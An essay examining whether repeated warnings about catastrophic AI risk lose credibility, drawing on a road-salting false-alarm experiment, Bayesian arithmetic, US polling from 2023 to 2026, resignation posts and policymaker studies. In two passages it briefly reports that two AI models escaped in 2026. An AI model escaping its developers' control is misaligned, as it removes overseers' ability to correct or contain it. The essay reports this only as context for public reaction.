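*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) varied false alarms directly in an experiment where students acted as managers of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 imaginary winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell below freezing, when the penalty was $5,000. On average, salting was therefore worth its cost whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent.

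Most students also got advice from a computer. For some, it recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10 per cent, and for others the threshold was 20, 30 or 40 per cent. A lower threshold meant more advice to salt and more false alarms. The researchers measured compliance by comparing the students' choices with those of a control group that got no advice, so a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

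| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False-alarm ratio | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Compliance | Trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 56 | 68 per cent | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
| 20 per cent | 45 | 64 per cent | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| 30 per cent | 30 | 60 per cent | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| 40 per cent | 15 | 53 per cent | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

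Trust rose as false alarms became rarer. Compliance was low when false alarms were most common, as the cry-wolf idea predicts, but lowest when they were rarest, perhaps because the computer then missed most of the frosts. The effect was moderate even at its clearest, with compliance of 1.05 compared with 1.16.

Even that difference is hard to attribute to false alarms. The ratio rose by only four points between the 20 and 10 per cent thresholds, but the quality of the advice also changed, because salting at a 10 per cent chance of frost loses money on average. Students may have ignored the most cautious computer because they noticed that it was too cautious.

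Half of the advised students also saw the chance of frost each night, and this helped more than reducing false alarms did. With the computer's threshold at 20 per cent, showing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Reducing false alarms by raising the threshold to 30 per cent, without showing the probability, made no significant difference to compliance, decision quality or trust. A student who has been told the chance of frost is 25 per cent has no particular reason to feel deceived if there is none.

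*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who issue warnings, recommends including uncertainty in every warning and telling the public why a false alarm happened. The road-salting work supports the first recommendation but offers only a discouraging hint about the second. In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc explained to some students how the computer reached its advice and told others that following it would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation improved their trust or decisions. But he gave these explanations in advance, and people may be more receptive to an honest account of a particular false alarm.

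Showing probabilities also had a drawback. In another version, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 17 per cent. But when the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because they thought such a small chance wasn't worth spending $1,000 on. Similarly, giving a low probability of an enormous loss from AI can protect the warner's credibility but make the audience less inclined to act.

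### How much credit a miss should cost

In principle, listeners should apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. They should compare how likely the observed events were if the warner was right with how likely they were if a sceptic was right.

Suppose a warner gives a catastrophe a 5 per cent chance each year, a sceptic gives it no chance, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Five years then pass without a catastrophe. The sceptic had given that outcome a probability of 1, and the warner had given it 0.95^5, or about 0.77. The listener's confidence in the warner should therefore fall from 50 per cent to 0.77 / (0.77 + 1), or about 44 per cent.

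If a warner says there is a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe this year, the probability of a quiet year is only 0.10 on this view. After one quiet year, the listener's confidence in the warner should therefore fall from 50 per cent to 0.10 / (0.10 + 1), or about 9 per cent. Confidence in the 5 per cent warner would take about 45 quiet years to fall as far.

These calculations treat the danger as constant, while many people who warn about AI think it grows as the systems improve. Suppose a third warner puts the danger at 1 per cent in the first year and doubles it every year, to 16 per cent in the fifth and 32 per cent in the sixth. A listener who starts out undecided between this warner and the sceptic should put the first year's danger at 0.5 per cent. If the warner is right, the probability of five quiet years is about 0.72, so after five such years the listener's confidence in the warner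 should fall from 50 to 42 per cent. The listener should then put the sixth year's danger at 42 per cent of 32 per cent, or about 13 per cent, and so should worry far more despite trusting the warner slightly less.

A warning that doesn't come true is also weaker evidence against the warner if people worked to prevent the disaster. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. They had been repairing the fault for more than a decade, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the alarm had been unwarranted. But any warner can claim afterwards that the warning prevented a disaster, so listeners need evidence that someone did the preventive work.

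The arithmetic only works if the warner gives a number. If an executive says only that AI "could" end humanity, some listeners will hear a remote possibility and others will hear a prediction for the next few years, which each uneventful year seems to refute. But a low number is so hard to discredit that a careless warner can give one with little risk of being proved wrong. Scoring many forecasts together reduces this problem. If someone makes a hundred separate forecasts of 5 per cent and none comes true, a sound forecaster would have had only about a 0.6 per cent chance of such a poor record.

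### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". People were starting to discount their predictions, he said, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo complained more broadly that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

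Guo's historical examples are weak comparisons for AI risk warnings. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires after fatal accidents, but neither group was predicting the end of the world. In 2008 some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. The relevant experts told them it wouldn't, whereas many AI experts are themselves giving the warning about AI.

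Roose's charge is harder to dismiss because he was describing how audiences react, and they may react that way whether or not it's fair. Judging whether it is fair requires examples of failed predictions. One defender of the safety advocates asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and nobody produced one that qualified. This isn't strong evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were on the defender's side. But the critics who make the accusation seldom quote a forecast either. The best-known warnings of 2023, including the pause letter and the extinction statement, didn't give a date for any catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton did estimate that year that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, but that range doesn't end until 2043.

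This defence succeeds partly because most of the warnings had no date to miss, and a listener may reasonably refuse to give credit for that. (Some people have made dated predictions about AI, and others have begun to grade them, as with the scenario *AI 2027*.)

The most common example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. The company at first withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to spread misinformation or cause other harm, but released it later that year. No disaster followed, and critics still cite it as the model that was "too dangerous to release".

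OpenAI delayed the release to study a risk it was unsure about, and the misuse it worried about was on a much smaller scale than catastrophe, so the case is not a failed prediction of catastrophe. A company that sees a 5 per cent chance of serious misuse might sensibly wait, even though nineteen times in twenty no serious misuse would follow. But OpenAI published no such figure, so nobody can say how surprising the lack of serious misuse was. The case resembles the disagreement among Trainor and colleagues' respondents. People who think the caution was reasonable remember a warning about something that didn't happen, while people who suspect OpenAI wanted publicity remember a warning that should never have been given.

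Some safety advocates have also left themselves open to the charge by proposing rules that now look far too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed heavy requirements for AI models trained with 10²³ or more computing operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers had already trained and released models above that level. Asking for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster, but someone who sees the models in ordinary use may not care about the difference.

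If the boldest advocate names a year and gets it wrong, the public may also hold it against the others. A tornado warning comes from a single agency, while AI warnings come from professors, companies, campaigners and anonymous accounts, who disagree about a great deal. In 2023 some people in the field were already worried that the warnings would look silly by 2028, just as the most dangerous period was beginning. Others replied that AI would by then be so obviously powerful that nobody would laugh. Two AI models reportedly escaped in 2026, after Roose spoke, but such an incident supports warnings about loss of control much more directly than it supports a forecast of extinction.

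### Drug doses and wolves

In his blog essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings with a story about a doctor. A patient wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor says nobody knows whether it's safe, the patient takes it anyway, and nothing happens. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and again nothing happens. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

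Every drug is poisonous at some dose, and each increase brought the patient closer to that dose, though nobody knew what it was. The doctor never said that 100 milligrams would kill. Alexander thinks that people who say AI is safe because earlier and smaller models were safe are making the patient's mistake. In his own example, the warner loses even less credibility than in the 5 per cent one. If a warner gives each step a 2 per cent chance of disaster, three safe steps should reduce a listener's confidence in the warner only from 50 to 48.5 per cent.

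Alexander also describes a case his argument does not cover, an imagined pundit named Penny Panic who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. There is no reason to think that the danger must arrive eventually or that it grows with each election, so listeners should stop believing her after enough failed predictions. They should lose confidence quickly if she claimed near certainty, but slowly if she claimed a 2 per cent chance.

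The argument depends on whether AI is more like the drug or more like Penny's elections. Alexander thinks it is more like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. That is a good reason to keep testing new models, however many old ones turned out safe, but it gives less support to warnings of extinction. A sceptic can agree that AI will become dangerous at some level of capability and still deny that any level would let it kill everyone. The story of the doctor doesn't address this objection, because it assumes that a lethal dose exists.

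Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. The same calculation gave the break-even point for salting roads, where the penalty was five times the cost of salt and the best available advice was wrong 64 per cent of the time. A good warning system for rare and terrible events will be wrong most of the time, because waiting for certainty would mean warning too late. Grace thinks the fear of "crying wolf" keeps people from mentioning real risks. She doesn't want to excuse every alarm, though, and proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them properly.

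One reader answered that the neighbours' interests matter as well as the shepherd's. An attack may be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd, who owns the sheep, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours, who have to get out of bed. The shepherd should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 per cent, but the neighbours should come only if it is above 10 per cent. If most shouts mean a 3 per cent chance, the neighbours will do better to stay in bed, and they'll still be there on the night when the shepherd has actually seen the wolf. Telling them to be more rational won't bring them back, because they haven't misjudged anything.

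This objection shows that Grace's 99 false alarms are tolerable only if somebody keeps responding to them. Warnings can take up a lot of listeners' time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion, although many ignored the warnings and so lost less. Forecasters had been warning whole counties about storms that would cross only a small part of them. In 2007 the Weather Service began to draw its warnings around the storm, which the paper predicted would shrink the warned area by 70 to 75 per cent.

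For most people, heeding an AI warning takes only a few minutes' attention and perhaps causes some worry. A company asked to delay a product, or a politician asked to spend a year on a bill, has to give up much more. If listeners respond as the neighbours do, those with the most to give up should stop heeding AI warnings before the general public does. Nobody has tested this for AI. In Ukraine, though, the response to air raid alerts fell about as much where false alarms were rare as where they were common, so false alarms may not be why people stop responding, even when responding is a heavy burden.

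Warners can keep their credibility by stating how likely the harm is. People could then ignore a 3 per cent risk and act on a 50 per cent one, and warners wouldn't have to hide small risks to keep their trust. Students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study complied more when they saw the chance of frost, which suggests that people can use such numbers. But frost is familiar, and its probabilities are based on a long record. AI catastrophe has no such record, so people may reasonably ask where an estimate of 3 per cent came from.

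## Has the public stopped paying attention to warnings about AI?

Americans' concern about AI has not fallen steadily since 2023, as it should have if repeated warnings had worn them out. Their concern that AI could end humanity fell until late 2024 and then recovered, and by September 2026 liberals were far more worried than they had been in 2023. But few voters rank AI among the most important issues, and polls can't show how many warnings respondents had heard.

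### The same question from 2023 to 2026

Pollsters can track concern over time only by repeating a question word for word. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults in early April 2023, shortly after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023), and another 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the results for March and June 2025.

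| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46 per cent | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43 per cent | YouGov |
| November and December 2024 | 36 per cent | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37 per cent | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43 per cent | YouGov |

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be chance, and it is the best polling evidence that the public was losing interest. Repetition may have caused it, but so may the fading novelty of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The question was also the last of only three in the April 2023 survey but one of many about AI in the June 2025 survey, and earlier questions can influence later answers.

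Fatigue doesn't easily explain the recovery. Concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, barely more than chance would produce in polls of about 1,100 people. But the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society also rose, from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March, 41 per cent in April and 47 per cent in June. The rise in both measures makes a real change more likely. The recovery would fit habituation if warnings had become rarer in 2024, but this series includes no count of warnings.

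It is also unclear whether the most famous warning, the extinction statement, affected these answers. Americans were slightly more concerned in April 2023, before the statement, than in November, after it. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the number of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. ChatGPT and the extinction statement both reached the British public around that time, so either could have caused the rise.

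### Liberals and conservatives move apart

By September 2026, 61 per cent of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 per cent in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern among conservatives had hardly changed, at 44 per cent compared with 45 in 2023. Unless moderates had become much less worried, more Americans were concerned than in 2023.

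The partisan gap in concern about AI seems to be recent. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Less than a year later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The questions differ, though probably not by enough to explain a 24-point gap. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum post about an earlier poll, had guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue.

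Simple weariness should have made both groups less concerned. The split looks more like the climate experiment described earlier, in which repeated messages polarized people according to their view of scientific authority. Some conservatives may still be tired of AI warnings. Their concern stayed level through a year of alarming news and might have risen if they had been paying more attention.

### Higher numbers from different questions

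Two other polls from September 2026 produced much higher figures. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

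These figures don't show that concern jumped by 20 or 30 points from YouGov's 43 per cent, because the pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and someone can worry about that without worrying that AI will actually end the human race. Politico's total includes everyone who saw only a moderate risk. YouGov once found that 41 per cent were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but that result doesn't belong in the series either, because the question didn't name AI.

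Quinnipiac repeated one question, about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September, after a summer of incidents and warnings, 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March. Yet most said they worried about human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own, the danger described in warnings about losing control of AI.

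Concern about jobs has also grown. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. On a similar question, the Pew Research Center found 64 per cent in 2024 and 71 per cent in 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Among people under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. However, YouGov found that the share of workers who expected job losses in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025.

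Given these results, the public is probably not tired of AI as a subject. But people can see layoffs and chatbots for themselves, so their growing worry about jobs is weak evidence of how they respond to warnings of catastrophe.

### How high AI ranks among people's problems

People have remained much more likely to worry about AI than to rank it among their most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

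About 2 per cent of voters both considered extinction from AI likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. So roughly 7 per cent of those who considered extinction likely (2 out of 27) ranked AI that high, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 out of 73). The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller, but this belief seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

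One explanation is that the belief is shallow. Another reader of the forum post warned that if pollsters ask about an idea people know nothing about, the answers won't reflect real belief, will be easily swayed and won't affect anyone's vote. Someone replied that the answers still suggest the public would be very worried if AI became a prominent issue. People may also expect the harm to fall on others. Eom and colleagues found that 49 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 per cent considered it that risky for themselves.

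Neither explanation requires fatigue, and AI also ranked fairly low as a concern when the warnings were new. In an April 2023 YouGov poll on ways the human race might end, at least four other possibilities worried more Americans than AI did.

A yearly survey by Chapman University in California, which asks Americans how much they fear a long list of things, suggests that AI has since moved up. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. Corrupt government officials came first, as usual, followed by another world war and then AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy came seventh. People who use AI a lot were less afraid of it.

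People can fear AI without making it a political priority, and the AI fears that Marketplace lists concern politics, the economy, the environment, work and relationships rather than extinction. Chapman did its survey in the spring and Jain's poll ended in early June, so neither can show whether the events of the summer and September moved AI up people's lists. But AI rose in the Chapman ranking, when it should have fallen if the public had been losing interest before the summer.

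### The case that extinction warnings have failed

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues made the most detailed case that the public has ignored warnings of extinction. Their evidence was the steady concern, low salience, scarce web searches and lack of mass mobilisation described earlier.

Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence for steady concern is weak. Their figure of around 60 per cent comes from different polls, including a British government survey from 2023 and their own foundation's survey of five countries in 2025. Similar results from different questions in different countries can't show that opinion stayed the same. YouGov's American figures fell by ten points and recovered by seven over much the same period. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some polls suggested a decline.

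Few people searched for "AI extinction", which suggests that the warnings never made many people curious about the subject. This is poor evidence of fatigue, because attention that was close to zero from the start had almost no room to fall. Searches are also a narrow measure, since someone who has just read a newspaper article about the extinction statement may not need to look up anything else.

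Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. So the public was still paying attention to bad news about AI. The reports were concrete and upsetting and involved children, so their effect may have had more to do with their content than with how new they were.

The lack of a mass movement is also less clear than in November 2025. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to figures quoted by Lichtenberg. They were campaigning against the industry that the warnings are about, though many were worried about electricity bills and water supplies.

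Trippenbach and colleagues are right that warnings of extinction had produced little visible action by late 2025, but they don't show that the same warnings had produced more action earlier.

### Three resignation posts

On social media, interest appears to have surged. Lichtenberg compares three resignation posts by researchers who left AI companies over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his drew about 1 million. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his passed 100 million within days.

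Coxon's post had about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, even though his warning was, by Lichtenberg's count, at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement of its kind since 2023. The drop in views from Leike to Sharma would fit an audience that tired a little more with each warning, but in that case Coxon's should have done worst.

The comparison is rough because Sharma's figure covers two days, Coxon's covers several, and Leike's has no stated period. Lichtenberg also treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts, although one person can view a post several times. The posts weren't equally alarming either. Coxon said that people's lives were at stake, while the line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike is a complaint about a company's priorities, though he calls the two posts "nearly identical". Three senior or specialist colleagues at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger,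 then publicly supported Coxon's account.

Another problem is that most of Coxon's audience was probably new. Leike's post reached at most about 6 million people, so unless Coxon's viewers each looked at Coxon's post many times, most of them hadn't seen Leike's, although some had presumably heard similar warnings in the news. The success of Coxon's post therefore can't rule out fatigue among people who follow the subject closely, because newcomers' views would hide any drop in theirs.

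In July 2026, after the reported escape of two OpenAI models, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing development. The reported escape also gave people who had dismissed loss of control as science fiction a recent example. A new reason for alarm can revive people's response to warnings after it has faded, as it did in Ukraine.

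Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Polling organisations found that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about rising electricity prices. People who already disliked the industry may have been more willing to listen to someone who had left it. Sharma posted just as opinion was turning, which is consistent with this explanation.

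However, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are distinct, though both are directed at AI. The polls partly support this view. An Associated Press poll, described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, found that about 60 per cent of voters favour limits on new data centres, regardless of party. If anger about data centres made people fear extinction, conservatives should have become more fearful too, but in YouGov's figures only liberals did. Anger could still have helped the post to spread, because people who dislike an industry can share a warning that embarrasses it even if they don't believe the warning.

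The remaining explanation is a cascade. Besides the availability cascade described earlier, Lichtenberg discusses the information cascade, in which people endorse a claim because many others have, instead of relying on their own judgement. Such a cascade can start almost by accident, for example when a website's algorithm promotes one post at the right moment, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right.

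A cascade could explain why one post spread so much further than similar ones, but it could explain almost any viral post in hindsight. In a cascade, people would also appear to agree more than they really do. That fits Quinnipiac's results, in which worry about human survival was widespread but expectations about daily life were unchanged, though the two questions are about different things. The idea that repetition steadily makes the claim more plausible fits less well with 2023 and 2024, when Americans kept hearing warnings of extinction and became less concerned.

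The escaped models, the anger about data centres and Coxon's post all came within eight months, so three view counts are not enough to separate these explanations. Incidents and existing hostility to the industry both fit the timing. Luck probably also accounts for a good deal of the difference, because a few posts get most of the attention on social media.

### Why experiments with one warning cannot detect fatigue

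Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing at random who sees a warning. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

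Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants generally worried much more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity.

Catastrophe headlines could still raise concern among people who had presumably met such warnings before. This counts against the idea that the public had stopped responding altogether, but it doesn't show whether people responded less than they once had. Fatigue means that each new warning raises a person's concern by less than the one before. An experiment that shows one warning to people who have already seen various unknown numbers of them measures only the average effect of one more. If that effect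 is five points, the first warning might have raised concern by fifteen points, or by five, or by two.

Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it gives each group about the same average exposure to earlier warnings. That makes the comparison between groups fair but removes the difference in exposure that a study of fatigue needs. Participants in an online experiment also read the headlines because the researchers ask them to, while people who are tired of warnings can scroll past them outside the experiment.

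Another way to look for fatigue is to compare people who know the arguments well with people who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) does this using the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, held in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

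Survey respondents twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most chose the same range both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The change depended on how much respondents had already heard about the subject.

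| How much people had already heard | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 per cent | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 per cent | 10 per cent | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 per cent | 3 per cent | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 per cent | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all, and the fall among experts comes from just two people.)

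The people who had heard the most responded the least. This could be fatigue, but they may instead have already taken the message into account, and the survey doesn't show which. Someone who has already considered an argument has no reason to change their mind on hearing it again, even if they find it as interesting as ever. Experts may also have found Kestin's counterarguments more persuasive. Their estimates hadn't started too high to rise further, since people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates before the event.

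The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the sentence in the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Almost half the people in the comparison had heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts, yet they still chose to attend. People tired of AI warnings had probably stayed at home. About half of the 180 people who came are missing from the comparison, and some of those who answered may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

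To detect fatigue, researchers would need to randomly assign how many AI warnings each person sees over several weeks, then show everyone the same final warning. If people who had seen ten warnings responded less to the final one than people who had seen none, repetition would be the likely cause, provided the researchers could show that the first group wasn't already convinced. The researchers who studied distracted driving varied exposure this way, but no published experiment seems to have done so with AI warnings.

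## Do policymakers discount repeated warnings about AI?

A minister who acts on a warning about AI may have to restrict an industry, spend public money and defend the decision at the next election, while a voter who believes one loses little if it proves wrong. Nobody seems to have measured whether politicians respond less to the tenth AI warning than to the first, but what they said and did in 2026 doesn't suggest fatigue. The most prominent refusal to act, by President Donald Trump, seems to owe more to disbelief and the cost of slowing down an industry than to hearing too many warnings.

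### Warnings about war and disease

In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, the political scientist Christoph Meyer (2020) contrasts experts, who seldom encounter warnings in their work and judge a claim by its method and evidence, with senior officials, who receive warnings from every side. These warnings usually come with a request for money, and officials have learnt to look for the interest behind them. An executive who warns of extinction from AI weeks before selling shares invites that suspicion.

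A warning also shifts some responsibility to the people being warned. According to the University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?*, people who didn't ask for a warning may see it as the warner's attempt to escape blame. A company that asks Congress to regulate AI while it keeps building more powerful models could easily give that impression.

*Warning about War* (2020), by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, examines how the American, British and German governments and three international organisations handled warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. In the last chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, the researchers argue that most of the analyses governments received weren't clearly presented as warnings, or buried the warning in hedged language and routine reports. They therefore think the usual explanation for such failures, that leaders had good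 warnings but lacked the will to act, overstates how many warnings leaders received. Anyone who suspects that officials are tired of AI warnings should likewise first check what those officials received.

The warners who were heeded tended to know the decision-makers personally and to have a good track record. They also understood the decision-makers' agenda, shared their broad political outlook and were willing to risk their own careers. One of the most successful warnings in the study described the suffering a conflict would cause and explained how the conflict would matter to evangelical Christian voters and might lose the government an election.

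The timing of a warning matters because officials compare a new danger with the last one they remember. In 2001 governments acted early to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia, while the lessons of Kosovo were still fresh. But these comparisons can also make officials less receptive to a warning. Critics accused the British government of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, which turned out much milder than expected, and many officials still remembered that criticism when COVID-19 arrived. Meyer mentions this while explaining why European officials may have underestimated the new virus, and it is the closest his account comes to describing a false-alarm effect among officials.

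Officials also want something they can do. Meyer thinks Imperial College London's model of COVID-19 was influential partly because it estimated deaths under each policy the government was considering. Warners can lose credibility, however, by proposing things officials consider impossible. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) advise organisations without credible proposals to concentrate on high-quality reporting. By that advice, a campaigner seeking a worldwide ban on advanced AI might do better to start with a careful account of an incident. But officials can be wrong about what is impossible. British officials at first thought a lockdown inconceivable but imposed one within weeks.

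*Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study, models an agency that warns of one threat after another, as the World Health Organization does. Whether people act depends on how accurate they think the agency's information is, so the agency must weigh getting a response now against keeping its reputation for later warnings. The model has only one agency. A senator who hears about AI from professors, executives and campaigners may find it much harder to judge each source's reputation separately.

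Meyer and his colleagues drew their conclusions from a few crises studied in hindsight. Wars and epidemics have many precedents, so an official can compare a new virus with an old one, but there is no similar event to compare with a warning of human extinction.

### An experiment with state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested AI messages on US state legislators. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control versions only described the think tank. Half the versions emphasised technological competition and half emphasised ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and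 China, and another was about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

An office counted as engaged if anyone in it clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The ethical versions did as well as the economic ones, whatever the legislator's party.

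A click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and an aide may have done the clicking. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators could have been tired of hearing about AI. The researchers compared versions of an email and didn't test the effect of repeated emails, so they couldn't have detected fatigue.

Two of the study's other results bear slightly on this question. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more. Legislators in other states may have been tiring of the subject, but they may equally have already known the information in the emails. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, which suggests that lack of time keeps many politicians from responding to messages they might welcome.

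Support for regulating AI grew among local US officials between 2022 and 2023. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

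ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the extinction statement appeared around the time of the second. The researchers emphasise ChatGPT but can't rule out other influences. 2023 is also too early to show how years of warnings affected these officials. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

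### What British lawmakers asked

Campaigners have published the most detailed accounts of how politicians react in private. Leticia García Martínez briefed members of both houses of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Most had at most three or four assistants, hardly any of whom had time to follow the subject. Many of the warnings since 2023 had probably never reached these lawmakers.

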